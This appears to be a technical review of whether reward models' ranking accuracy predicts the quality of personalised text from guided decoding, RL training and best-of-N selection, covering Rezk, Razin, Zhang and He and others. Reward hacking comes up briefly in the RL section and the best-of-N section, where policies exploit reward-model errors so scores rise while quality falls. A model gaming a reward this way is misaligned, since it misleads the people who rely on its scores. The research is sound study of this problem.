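| Small network per user, averaged version | 77.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
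| Small network per user | 76.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Shared | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Shared, reward averaged over tokens | 38.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| None (policy alone) | – | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy. The small network per user fell from 77% to 50–55%. No reward model except LoRe improved on the policy alone, which is surprising because a weight of zero would have matched it. Either the search left out weights near zero, or weights that suited the ten training users didn't suit the 31 new ones.

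Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's tau to compare how ranking accuracy and policy accuracy rank the same methods. Tau is the share of method pairs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. On TL;DR, the reported tau is 0.31 for the smallest policy, which means that the two measures put about two thirds of method pairs in the same order. For the larger policies, it is 0.08 and 0.09.

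The averages in the table give somewhat different values, 0.21 for the smallest policy and −0.14 for the other two. The published figures presumably treat each training run as a separate data point. LoRe strongly affects the result because it comes first on both measures. Without it, the averages give −0.05 for the smallest policy and −0.52 for the other two.

On PRISM, the reported tau is between 0.17 and 0.29. Rezk and colleagues emphasise that VPL has the highest policy accuracy even though its ranking accuracy is more than 9 points below the shared model's. Their appendix shows this reversal only for the two smaller policies.

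| Policy's parameters | Shared model's policy accuracy (%) | VPL's policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| 3 billion | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 63.8 |

These figures come from the 139-pair sample, in which each pair counts for 0.7 points, so VPL's largest lead is fewer than three pairs. VPL's standard deviation between training runs is also about 2 to 4 points. The data do support the weaker claim that a lead of more than 9 points in ranking accuracy shrank to almost nothing in policy accuracy.

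The shared model has the same policy accuracy with all four policies, which is odd because they range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and must assign different probabilities. The reward probably outweighed those probabilities in nearly every pair. But if the reward for the finished answer had decided every pair, policy accuracy would equal the model's ranking accuracy on the same pairs, which was 77.9%. The two may differ because the combined score includes rewards for unfinished text, as decoding does, and these favour different answers from the reward for the finished text. This is an inference from the published numbers, and a reporting error could also explain them.

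Ranking accuracy can still help a team choose a model when tau is low, because the team needs only the best model, not the whole order. On TL;DR, LoRe had the highest ranking accuracy of the models that can guide decoding, and the highest policy accuracy with every policy. On PRISM, the shared model came first in ranking accuracy and first or second in policy accuracy.

### From ranking accuracy to written text

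TL;DR and PRISM record which answers people chose, but not what those people would have written themselves. Pref-LaMP does, because each preferred answer is the title an author gave their own paper. For each rejected title, Rezk and colleagues searched for similar abstracts by other authors and used the title of one of those papers. They first tried rejected titles generated by a language model, but a simple classifier could identify those by traces of machine writing, without learning anything about preferences.

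The policy then writes a title for each abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the author's. Suppose the author wrote "Learning reward models from sparse preferences" and the policy writes "Reward models for sparse user preferences". Each title has six words and they share four, so the score is 67 out of 100. Rezk and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, which gives credit for shared words in the same order, and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meaning.

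The table below gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy. The last column is the share of titles that each reward model itself scored above the unguided title for the same abstract.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 (± standard deviation between runs) | Win rate by its own scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 85.0 | 68.3 | 45.14 ± 0.03 | 99.9 |
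| LoRe, alternating version | 85.0 | 65.8 | 39.74 ± 9.42 | 96.3 |
| Shared, reward averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 78.0 | 36.43 ± 1.99 | 89.4 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 71.3 | 43.30 ± 0.96 | 100.0 |
| Small network per user, averaged version | 67.3 | 63.2 | 45.16 ± 0.05 | 70.1 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 69.7 | 45.14 ± 0.03 | 73.8 |
| Small network per user | 65.3 | 63.5 | 44.75 ± 0.75 | 61.5 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 68.8 | 44.99 ± 0.29 | 56.1 |
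| VPL | 43.6 | 66.8 | 36.00 ± 14.93 | 50.5 |
| None (unguided) | – | – | 44.86 | – |

LoRe and the shared model differ by 19 points in ranking accuracy, yet both score 45.14 on ROUGE-1. The two models that tie for the highest ranking accuracy are more than 5 points apart in ROUGE-1. PReF ranks pairs barely better than chance but comes within 0.2 points of the best ROUGE-1 score. Across the four policy sizes, all three accuracy and win-rate measures correlate weakly and negatively with ROUGE-1, with a reported tau of −0.15 to −0.11 for ranking accuracy, −0.16 to −0.02 for policy accuracy, and −0.19 to −0.03 for the self-judged win rate.

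The shared model that averages rewards over tokens has the highest policy accuracy of any reward model at every policy size, about 78% to 79%, but titles generated with its guidance score 6.5 to 11 points lower on ROUGE-1 than unguided ones. Choosing a reward model for this task by policy accuracy would therefore have made the titles much worse by this measure.

The same gap is smaller for personalised DPO. Its policy accuracy is 77.6%, but its ROUGE-1 score is only 0.3 points higher than the unguided 0.5-billion-parameter policy's.

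The way Rezk and colleagues built the pairs may partly explain the missing correlation. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a reward model can get most pairs right by checking which title fits the abstract, without using the author's style. The shared model reaches 85% accuracy without being given the author's identity. But checking fit is of little use for improving a policy that already writes titles to fit the abstract. A test in which both titles fitted the same abstract would measure personal taste better, and its results might better predict the quality of the text.

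### When a reward model judges its own output

Papers on reward-guided decoding often report that guidance raises the average reward. That reward comes from the same model that guided the text, so a high score may only show that decoding produced text the model scores highly. If the model mispredicts what the user wants, text that reflects its errors will still score well.

Pref-LaMP shows how misleading it can be to judge guided text by the scores of the reward model that guided it. By GenARM's own scores, its guided text beat unguided text in 99.8% to 100% of cases at every policy size. But its ROUGE-1 score was half a point higher than the unguided score with the smallest policy and lower with the other three. With the smallest policy, the token-averaging shared model had a win rate of 98.4% by its own scores, but its titles scored 9 ROUGE-1 points below unguided ones.

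In the 3-billion-parameter results, self-judged win rates broadly follow ranking accuracy. The four models that ranked about 85% of pairs correctly had self-judged win rates of 89% or more, while the others had rates below 75%. Neither measure predicts ROUGE-1, although a team might take their agreement as confirmation.

Rezk and colleagues cite Khanov and colleagues' paper on ARGS as an example of circular evaluation. The criticism is fair for the paper's main measure, a 19.6% rise in average reward, because the same reward model guided the text and scored it. But Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts, and it rated the guided answer better than or equal to the ordinary one in 64.3% of cases. This is independent evidence that guidance can work, though the figure includes ties. GPT-4 also judged general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so its ratings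 are weak evidence of whether guided text suits one user's taste.

### How much can so few methods show?

The correlations are very imprecise. If two measures are unrelated, the standard error of Kendall's tau across $n$ methods is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.29 for eight methods and 0.27 for nine. A reported tau of 0.31 across eight methods is therefore compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.9. On Pref-LaMP, which has nine methods, a tau of −0.15 is compatible with about −0.7 to 0.4. The data exclude neither zero nor a sizeable positive correlation.

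With eight methods, two measures must order at least 23 of the 28 pairs the same way (a tau of 0.64) for their agreement to be significant at the 5% level. Reliably detecting a true tau of 0.3 would take about 40 methods, several times as many as Rezk and colleagues could test.

Repeating the test with four policy sizes adds less evidence than four independent tests would, because the same reward models guide all four policies. Separate training runs don't add new designs either. The methods are also not independent of one another, since they include two versions each of LoRe, the small network and the standard shared model. The sign of the correlation is also uncertain. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the averages give a tau of +0.06 between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1, while the published value is −0.15.

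Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the same question without personalisation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. In experiments with synthetic preferences, they found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. A weak positive correlation would also be compatible with Rezk and colleagues' data.

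The individual counterexamples are stronger evidence than the correlations. They show that a reward model can have much higher ranking accuracy than another without improving ROUGE-1, and that high policy accuracy can accompany much worse text. They don't show how often this happens, or whether it would happen with larger reward models. The reward models that guided a 7-billion-parameter policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and their scores may have been too crude to improve text from a much more capable policy.

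### Did the rewards influence the wording?

The shared model, LoRe and the averaged version of the small network have almost the same ROUGE-1 score at every policy size. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, all three score 45.47. Their BERTScores also differ by no more than about 0.03 points at every size. LoRe's ranking accuracy varies by 8 points between training runs, but its ROUGE-1 score varies by only a few hundredths of a point. If reward models had much influence on the wording, models that disagree about so many pairs should lead to different titles.

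The methods with low averages fit this explanation too. Alternating LoRe averages 38.55 with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the standard deviation between runs is 11.99. Three runs would produce exactly these figures if two scored 45.47 and one scored about 25. The two higher-scoring runs would then match the other three models to two decimal places. The same calculation gives similar results at the other sizes, and VPL's figures also fit two ordinary runs and one very bad one.

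Guidance on Pref-LaMP therefore probably either left the wording nearly the same, whichever reward model was used, or ruined the text in most cases, though this is an inference from summary statistics. If so, the ROUGE-1 scores mostly reflect whether the reward was strong enough to ruin the text, and they are little help in judging whether accurate rewards are better than inaccurate ones.

Rezk and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on this dataset in a way that makes weak guidance more likely. They chose the weight with the highest harmonic mean of ROUGE-1, policy accuracy and inverse perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a high probability. A harmonic mean depends most on its smallest component. If the perplexity were 5, its inverse would be 0.2, well below typical values for the other two, so a weight that made the text less probable would lower the mean considerably.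 Using ROUGE-1 for both tuning and the final result may also have slightly inflated the reward models' scores.

The self-judged win rates complicate this explanation. The shared model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, so the two sets of titles can't be identical. The guided titles also score 0.3 to 1.6 points higher on ROUGE-1, and this gain is nearly the same for all three reward models. Perhaps guidance changed something that barely affects ROUGE-1, such as punctuation or how the title ends. Different decoding settings for the guided and unguided runs could also raise ROUGE-1 by a similar amount for all three models.

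A simple check would be to run the guided decoder with and without the reward ($\lambda = 0$) and count how many titles change. Counting how many change when one reward model is swapped for another would show whether the choice of model affects the text at all.

### Rewards for unfinished text

A reward model may also have little useful influence because it has learned to score only finished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished answers any score, because its training loss includes only the scores of complete ones.

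In their extreme example, a reward model gives every unfinished answer a reward of zero and every finished answer the correct reward. Its ranking accuracy could be perfect, but during decoding every candidate for the next token would get the same reward until the final token, so the policy would write almost exactly what it would have without guidance. This would explain why the titles share nearly all their words whichever reward model is used, though no one has shown that this happened on Pref-LaMP.

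Khanov and colleagues may have seen a similar problem. As they raised the weight on the reward, the average reward of the finished answers rose at first and then fell. They suggest that a high weight favours short-term reward and so makes the answer as a whole worse.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on fragments. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same number of tokens and keep the original label, so the start of the preferred answer counts as preferred. With enough data, the reward then reflects how likely a fragment is to become the answer people prefer. In their experiments without personalisation, this method gave better text than ARGS and similar results to PPO and DPO. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes instead scoring a fragment by the reward of the best complete answer that starts with it.

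GenARM, a third approach, scores a text by summing log-probabilities from a second language model, so each token contributes separately (*PARM*, 2025). This should suit it to decoding, yet on Pref-LaMP it did no better than the standard shared model. Rezk and colleagues infer that the problem may be more fundamental than how fragments are scored. That is possible, but GenARM was trained on the same pairs as the other models and, like them, may have learned mainly to recognise titles that belong to the wrong paper.

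### Is the author's title what the user wants?

A paper can have many good titles, but ROUGE-1 penalises those that use different words from the author's. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) notes that such measures can't separate personalisation from other qualities of a text. A generated title can share words with the real one because both name the paper's subject, even if the styles differ. BERTScore penalises rewording less, but *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) argues that it also fails to capture individual preferences or to allow for several valid answers.

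Paper titles may also leave limited room for personal style. *MoF* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write titles for the same LaMP task from which Rezk and colleagues built their benchmark. Its ROUGE-1 score was 42.2 with no examples of the author's earlier titles, 43.4 with one and 43.3 with two. But Rezk and colleagues' largest policy gained 3.4 points when its prompt contained relevant examples, so ROUGE-1 can show an improvement on this task. Part of such a gain may come from learning the usual format of a title.

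Automatic measures often differ on which text is best. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of 0.66 between ROUGE and BERTScore on LaMP's paper titles. On LaMP's news headlines, it found a correlation of only 0.10 between ROUGE and the scores of a strong language model that had seen the user's history. The paper concludes that the language model is a poor judge of personal style, but the low correlation could also mean that ROUGE misses qualities users care about. Only the users could settle this, and Rezk and colleagues didn't ask any to compare guided and unguided text.

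### Better titles were within reach

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) provide evidence in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that a lack of better titles was not why ROUGE-1 hardly moved. They sampled 64 titles for each abstract in the LaMP task from a 7-billion-parameter policy of the same family. Picking the title closest to the author's own gives the largest improvement that any reward model could achieve by choosing among them. The best of four general-purpose reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, achieved 2% of that improvement. The reward models saw examples of the author's earlier titles, so they had some information about the user.

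Ma and colleagues then trained a network of under 3 million parameters on titles the policy had written, labelled by their ROUGE-L similarity to the author's title. It chose titles closer to the author's than any of the general-purpose models did. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did even better after training on the same kind of data. So a reward model that is better at distinguishing the policy's candidates can lead to text closer to the user's, at least by word overlap. Pref-LaMP's ranking test measures a different skill, because it pairs titles from different papers.

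Guided decoding still worked poorly. When Ma and colleagues used their small network to guide the policy as it wrote a single title, the gain on short texts was only about as large as that from choosing the best of two to four samples. On news headlines, the guided title was worse than a single unguided sample. These results support Rezk and colleagues' doubts about guided decoding, even when the model has learned from suitable examples.

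The improvement may also have little to do with individual taste. Ma and colleagues tested personalised reward models, including VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, on explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user. Replacing each user's fitted settings with someone else's changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy wrote the candidates after seeing a summary of the user's tastes, which may have left little for the reward model to add. A reward model can therefore bring text closer to what a user wrote without learning anything useful about that user.

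## Why can a reward model rank well on average and still choose badly?

A reward model can rank held-out preference pairs well and still do little better than chance on the candidates a policy produces. The held-out pairs often contrast answers from different chatbots or, in Pref-LaMP, titles from different papers, whereas a policy's answers to one prompt tend to resemble one another.

Suppose the error in the difference between two scores follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The reward model then ranks a pair correctly 84% of the time when a user values one answer a full point above the other, but only 60% of the time when the true difference is a quarter of a point.

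In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) observed this pattern when GPT-5 compared pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on 66% of pairs with a small gap in quality and 94% of pairs with a large one.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

An answer is on-policy if it comes from the policy that the reward model will steer, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models that differed only in how many of the training prompts came with on-policy pairs of answers, then measured their accuracy on both kinds. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, labelled every pair in place of human judges.

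| Training prompts with on-policy pairs (%) | Accuracy on off-policy pairs (%) | Accuracy on on-policy pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| 25 | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| 50 | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| 75 | 73.2 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 66.0 |

Of the five reward models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy has the lowest on-policy accuracy, so a team that tested them on ordinary held-out pairs would pick the one that is worst at ranking the policy's answers. Training on a mix with 75% on-policy prompts lowers accuracy by 3 points on off-policy pairs and raises it by 7 on on-policy pairs. Even the best on-policy accuracy is only 66%, so close candidates remain hard to rank after training on them.

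The answers used to train a reward model also affect the finished policy. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter policy won 26.8% of comparisons when its reward model was trained on the policy's own answers, and 22.4% when it was trained on a much stronger model's answers. Training the reward model on both raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the policy scored no higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than it did with its own answers alone. GPT-4.1 both labelled the training pairs and judged the comparisons, so the extra wins may reflect superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly, as the paper also concludes.

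During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers also move away from those used to test the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that accuracy on the original answers then guarantees little, because training searches for answers with high scores and some of those scores are high by mistake. If the policy finds enough of these mistakes, its reward keeps rising while the quality of its text falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

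The same problem affects the choice of checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out a judgement instead of only returning a number. Among those that reason before judging, partly trained checkpoints sometimes guided a policy better than fully trained ones. Longer training can therefore make a reward model less useful for guiding a policy, even if the model scores well on a fixed set of pairs.

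### Agreement across prompts doesn't help within one

Some evaluations report the correlation between scores and true quality over a whole dataset, which can be even more misleading than ranking accuracy. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Over all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but this fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both.

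A reward model's scores can correlate well with the reference labels overall and still be poor for choosing between answers, because some prompts get better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Scoring all four answers to an easy question highly raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose among them. Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. The highest-scored answer was the best one 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

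Ties made this worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt got equal scores 67% of the time. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, the system picks one at random and gets 0.74 on average instead of 0.90. Comparing answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the gain on close candidates is probably smaller.

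Ranking accuracy avoids the problem of differences between prompts, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. But if a test set has many easy pairs, a model can have a high average accuracy while failing on the close ones.

### Accurate rewards that hardly differ

Even a reward model that ranks every candidate correctly can train a policy very slowly. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average, and less likely if it is below. In the simplest case, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$ that sets its probability. The push on that number is

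$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. Suppose the policy writes the formal note and the casual note equally often. If user B's reward model scores them 0 and 1, the push towards the casual note is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If it scores them 0.50 and 0.51, the push is 0.0025, a hundred times weaker. Both reward models have a ranking accuracy of 100%.

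Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the reward over answers sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The result also applies to true quality, so low variance delays real improvement as well as improvement in the reward model's scores. The gradient can't recover quickly, because low variance also limits how fast it can grow.

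Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't solve the problem, even though it multiplies the variance by 100. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and larger rewards also amplify the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and found in preliminary tests that rescaling didn't change the pattern.

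A second theorem proves that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one excellent answer a very high score and ranks all the others backwards. The theorem proves only that such models can exist, which is little evidence of how often real reward models behave this way. It also assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer and that training uses the exact gradient.

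### How well does reward variance predict improvement?

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model to the five in the table. It used ArmoRM's scores, divided by 1,000 for half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but lowered the variance. They then used each reward model to train the policy with RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute. The table gives the correlation between each property of a reward model and the improvement after one pass through the prompts.

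| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in its own reward | Correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

These figures seem to be limited evidence that accuracy is useless or harmful, because they appear to rest on only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The other five have exactly the same ranking by reward variance as by on-policy accuracy, so without the artificial model we couldn't tell from the experiment which of the two matters. The evidence against off-policy accuracy is stronger, because ranking the five trained models by it nearly reverses that order.

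The correlations also describe only the start of training. For the first couple of passes, some of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's original scores, which define true quality in this experiment. With more training, those models' gains levelled off sooner, and true quality sometimes fell. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match.

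None of these experiments involved personal preferences. If one policy learns from many users' rewards at once, users whose rewards differ little from one answer to another would presumably have little influence on it. Poddar and colleagues noticed differences in reward scale, so training could plausibly neglect some users in this way.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the starting variance can mislead too. The paper considers an excellent answer with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and bad ones with −1. Suppose the policy initially writes the excellent answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 94% and bad ones 5%. The average reward is 0.71, so the push towards the mediocre answer is nearly 30 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one. The policy soon writes almost nothing but the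 mediocre answer, the variance collapses and training stalls.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy doesn't get stuck on it and moves straight to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time, even though the correct rewards have higher variance at the start. Ranking accuracy would still penalise the error.

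They then used 13 public reward models to train each of four policies. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the improvement in true reward was weak for some policies and negative for others. They also tried a more forgiving measure, which counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\,\}.$$

The new measure ignores a ranking error when the rejected answer $y^-$ scores below the policy's average $\bar r(x)$, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. It was usually a better predictor of improvement, but its correlation with improvement never reached 0.4. Accuracy on a general benchmark was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

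A reward model that improves one policy can harm another. One reward model in this experiment ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly and produced the largest improvement of all 13 in a policy from the OLMo family. With a Llama policy of similar size, it lowered the true reward by 1.9 points, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Its ranking accuracy was the same in both cases because the test used the same pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that a reward model's success in training depends on whether it comes from the same model lineage as the policy.

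*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a failure that accuracy didn't reveal. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores rose mainly because the policy's answers got longer, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable. The paper concludes that such behaviour matters more for training than benchmark scores do. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the rewards during training to increase their variance. This could speed up learning from an inaccurate reward model as well as from an accurate one.

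### The most that best-of-N can gain

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them do no harm unless rounding turns them into ties. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Real reward models are far from perfect, and *Test-Time Personalization*, by Linhai Zhang and Yulan He, works out how much their errors worsen the selection when users differ.

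Zhang and He had a 4-billion-parameter policy write up to 30 candidates for each prompt in five personalised writing tasks: news headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. They defined a candidate's true quality as its ROUGE similarity to what the user had written. They trained their reward models on these scores for the policy's own candidates, so a mismatch between training pairs and candidates can't explain the failures they found.

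They first calculated the gain from perfect selection. Suppose the quality of a candidate has mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The expected quality of the best of $N$ independent candidates is then at most

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the exponential of the largest value can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of all $N$ values. For any positive $\lambda$, this limits the expected gain to $\ln N/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$ minimises that limit and gives the formula.

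Going from 5 candidates to 30 raises the ceiling on the possible gain by only 45%. The ceiling is also somewhat high. The best of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, but the formula gives 2.61. Zhang and He therefore replace $\sqrt{2}$ with a constant $c$, which they fit to the results of perfect selection on each task.

A real reward model achieves only part of this gain. If its scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, the expected quality of its choice is

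$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma c\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

The highest score among $N$ candidates is about $c\sqrt{\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average score. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true quality, the top-scoring candidate's true quality is, on average, only $\rho$ times as many standard deviations above the average quality. A correlation of 0.3 therefore captures 30% of the possible gain. With a correlation of zero, extra candidates don't help, and with a negative correlation they make the expected choice worse.

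If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation between them determines how often the reward model ranks a pair of candidates correctly. A correlation of 0.3 gives 60% accuracy, and 0.6 gives about 70%. A reward model needs accuracy well above chance on the policy's own candidates to make best-of-N worthwhile.

The straight-line assumption is least likely to hold among the best candidates, where selection happens. Zhang and He acknowledge that differences between good candidates are harder to predict, so the correlation among them is usually lower than the correlation across all candidates.

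### Users with flat scores and prompts with reversed ones

Zhang and He compared a shared reward model with a separate model for each user. On paper titles, the shared model chose no better than chance. On product reviews, the per-user models chose worse than the shared one, although their average correlation with true quality was slightly higher (0.43 against 0.40).

They trace these results to two kinds of failure. One is user-level collapse, where the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything for a particular user. They count a user as collapsed if the correlation between scores and quality is below 0.1. On product reviews, 25% of users collapsed under the per-user models and none under the shared model.

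The other failure, which they call query-level reward hacking, occurs when the correlation across a single prompt's candidates is negative, so the reward model tends to prefer the worse ones. On paper titles, this happened for 46% of prompts under the shared model and 37% under the per-user models.

The term "hacking" probably overstates the problem on paper titles. Random scores would produce a negative correlation on half of all prompts, so a negative correlation on 46% mostly indicates that the reward model has almost no useful signal. The shared model's results on headlines are better evidence of a reward model scoring worse outputs higher. With one of the policies, choosing the candidate the shared model scored highest out of 30 lowered ROUGE from 0.376 to 0.316.

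The failures are partly predictable. Zhang and He split users into halves according to how much the true quality of their candidates varied. On headlines, the per-user models collapsed for 33% of users in the low-variation half, compared with 7% in the other half. When all of a user's candidates are about equally good, a model can do fairly well by always predicting their average quality. On Reddit posts, however, the collapse rate was 25% in both halves. Reversal is more common when a prompt's candidates are close in quality. On Reddit posts, the shared model reversed 43% of these prompts, compared with 8% of prompts with widely spread candidates.

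### A formula for the gain

Zhang and He combine the two failures in one formula for the average over users:

$$\bar U(N) \approx \bar\mu + (1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\bar\rho_+ - \beta\,|\bar\rho_-|\big]\,\bar\sigma c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of users who collapse, and $\beta$ is the share of the remaining users' prompts where the correlation is negative. The average correlation is $\bar\rho_-$ on those prompts and $\bar\rho_+$ on their other prompts. The expression in square brackets is the average correlation within a prompt for users who haven't collapsed. The formula counts collapsed users as zero and assumes that the spread $\bar\sigma$ is about the same for everyone.

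The expression between $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$ is the effective correlation, the share of the possible gain that the reward model achieves. Two invented reward models, X and Y, show how a model that is excellent for most users can do worse than a mediocre one that never fails badly.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users who collapse ($\alpha$) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prompts with reversed scores ($\beta$) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
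| Average correlation on other prompts ($\bar\rho_+$) | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Average correlation on reversed prompts ($\bar\rho_-$) | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Effective correlation | 0.30 | 0.33 |

For X, the bracketed term is $0.80 \times 0.55 - 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.40$, and multiplying by 0.75 to account for the collapsed users leaves 0.30. For Y, it is $0.85 \times 0.42 - 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.33$, with no deduction for collapsed users. Y is therefore better for the population as a whole, although X is better for three users in four. If a team could identify the other quarter and give them Y, the effective correlation would rise to 0.38, assuming Y works as well for them as for everyone else.

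The formula also explains how a reward model with a high overall correlation can choose poorly. On headlines, the per-user models' scores had a correlation of 0.79 with true quality. Yet using them to choose among 30 candidates improved ROUGE by only 8% over a random choice, while perfect selection would have improved it by nearly 80%. The effective correlation was 0.09, which fits that result well. The 0.79 presumably includes differences between prompts, as in Landesberg's experiment, so the models could predict which articles would get good headlines but not which headline was best for a given article.

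Zhang and He report that the formula's predictions are within 3% of the observed ROUGE scores on average, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because ROUGE often changes little. On abstracts, with a policy that saw only a description of the user's style, even their best reward model improved ROUGE by only 7%, so a prediction of no gain would have been off by at most 7%. They also measured $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the correlations on the same validation data as the curves. The formula is therefore better supported as an explanation of known results than as a way to predict results for new users.

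It fits the shared model worst on headlines and titles, with errors of 9% and 7%. On headlines it predicts a nearly flat curve, while the shared model's choices were sometimes worse than random. The reward model may be especially unreliable about the candidates it scores highest, which an average correlation wouldn't reveal.

### Learning how far to trust each example

To reduce both failures, Zhang and He have each user's reward model predict two numbers for every candidate: its expected quality $m$ and a variance $s^2$ that reflects how uncertain the prediction is. If the true quality is $q$, training minimises

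$$\frac{1}{2}\log s^2 + \frac{(q-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The second term penalises errors less when the predicted variance is high, and the first stops the model from predicting high variance everywhere. The pull on $m$ is the error divided by $s^2$. If a prediction is wrong by 0.2, the pull is 20 when $s^2 = 0.01$ but 5 when $s^2 = 0.04$. Examples the model can't predict therefore influence it less. Zhang and He argue that this keeps confusing examples from flattening the scores or teaching the model false patterns.

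A second loss trains the model to separate good candidates from slightly better ones. The system then chooses the candidate with the highest $m$, ignoring the variance. None of the tested ways of using the variance at this stage, such as avoiding uncertain candidates, did better.

The table gives the effective correlation of each kind of reward model.

| Task | Shared | Per-user | Per-user with learned variance |
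|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
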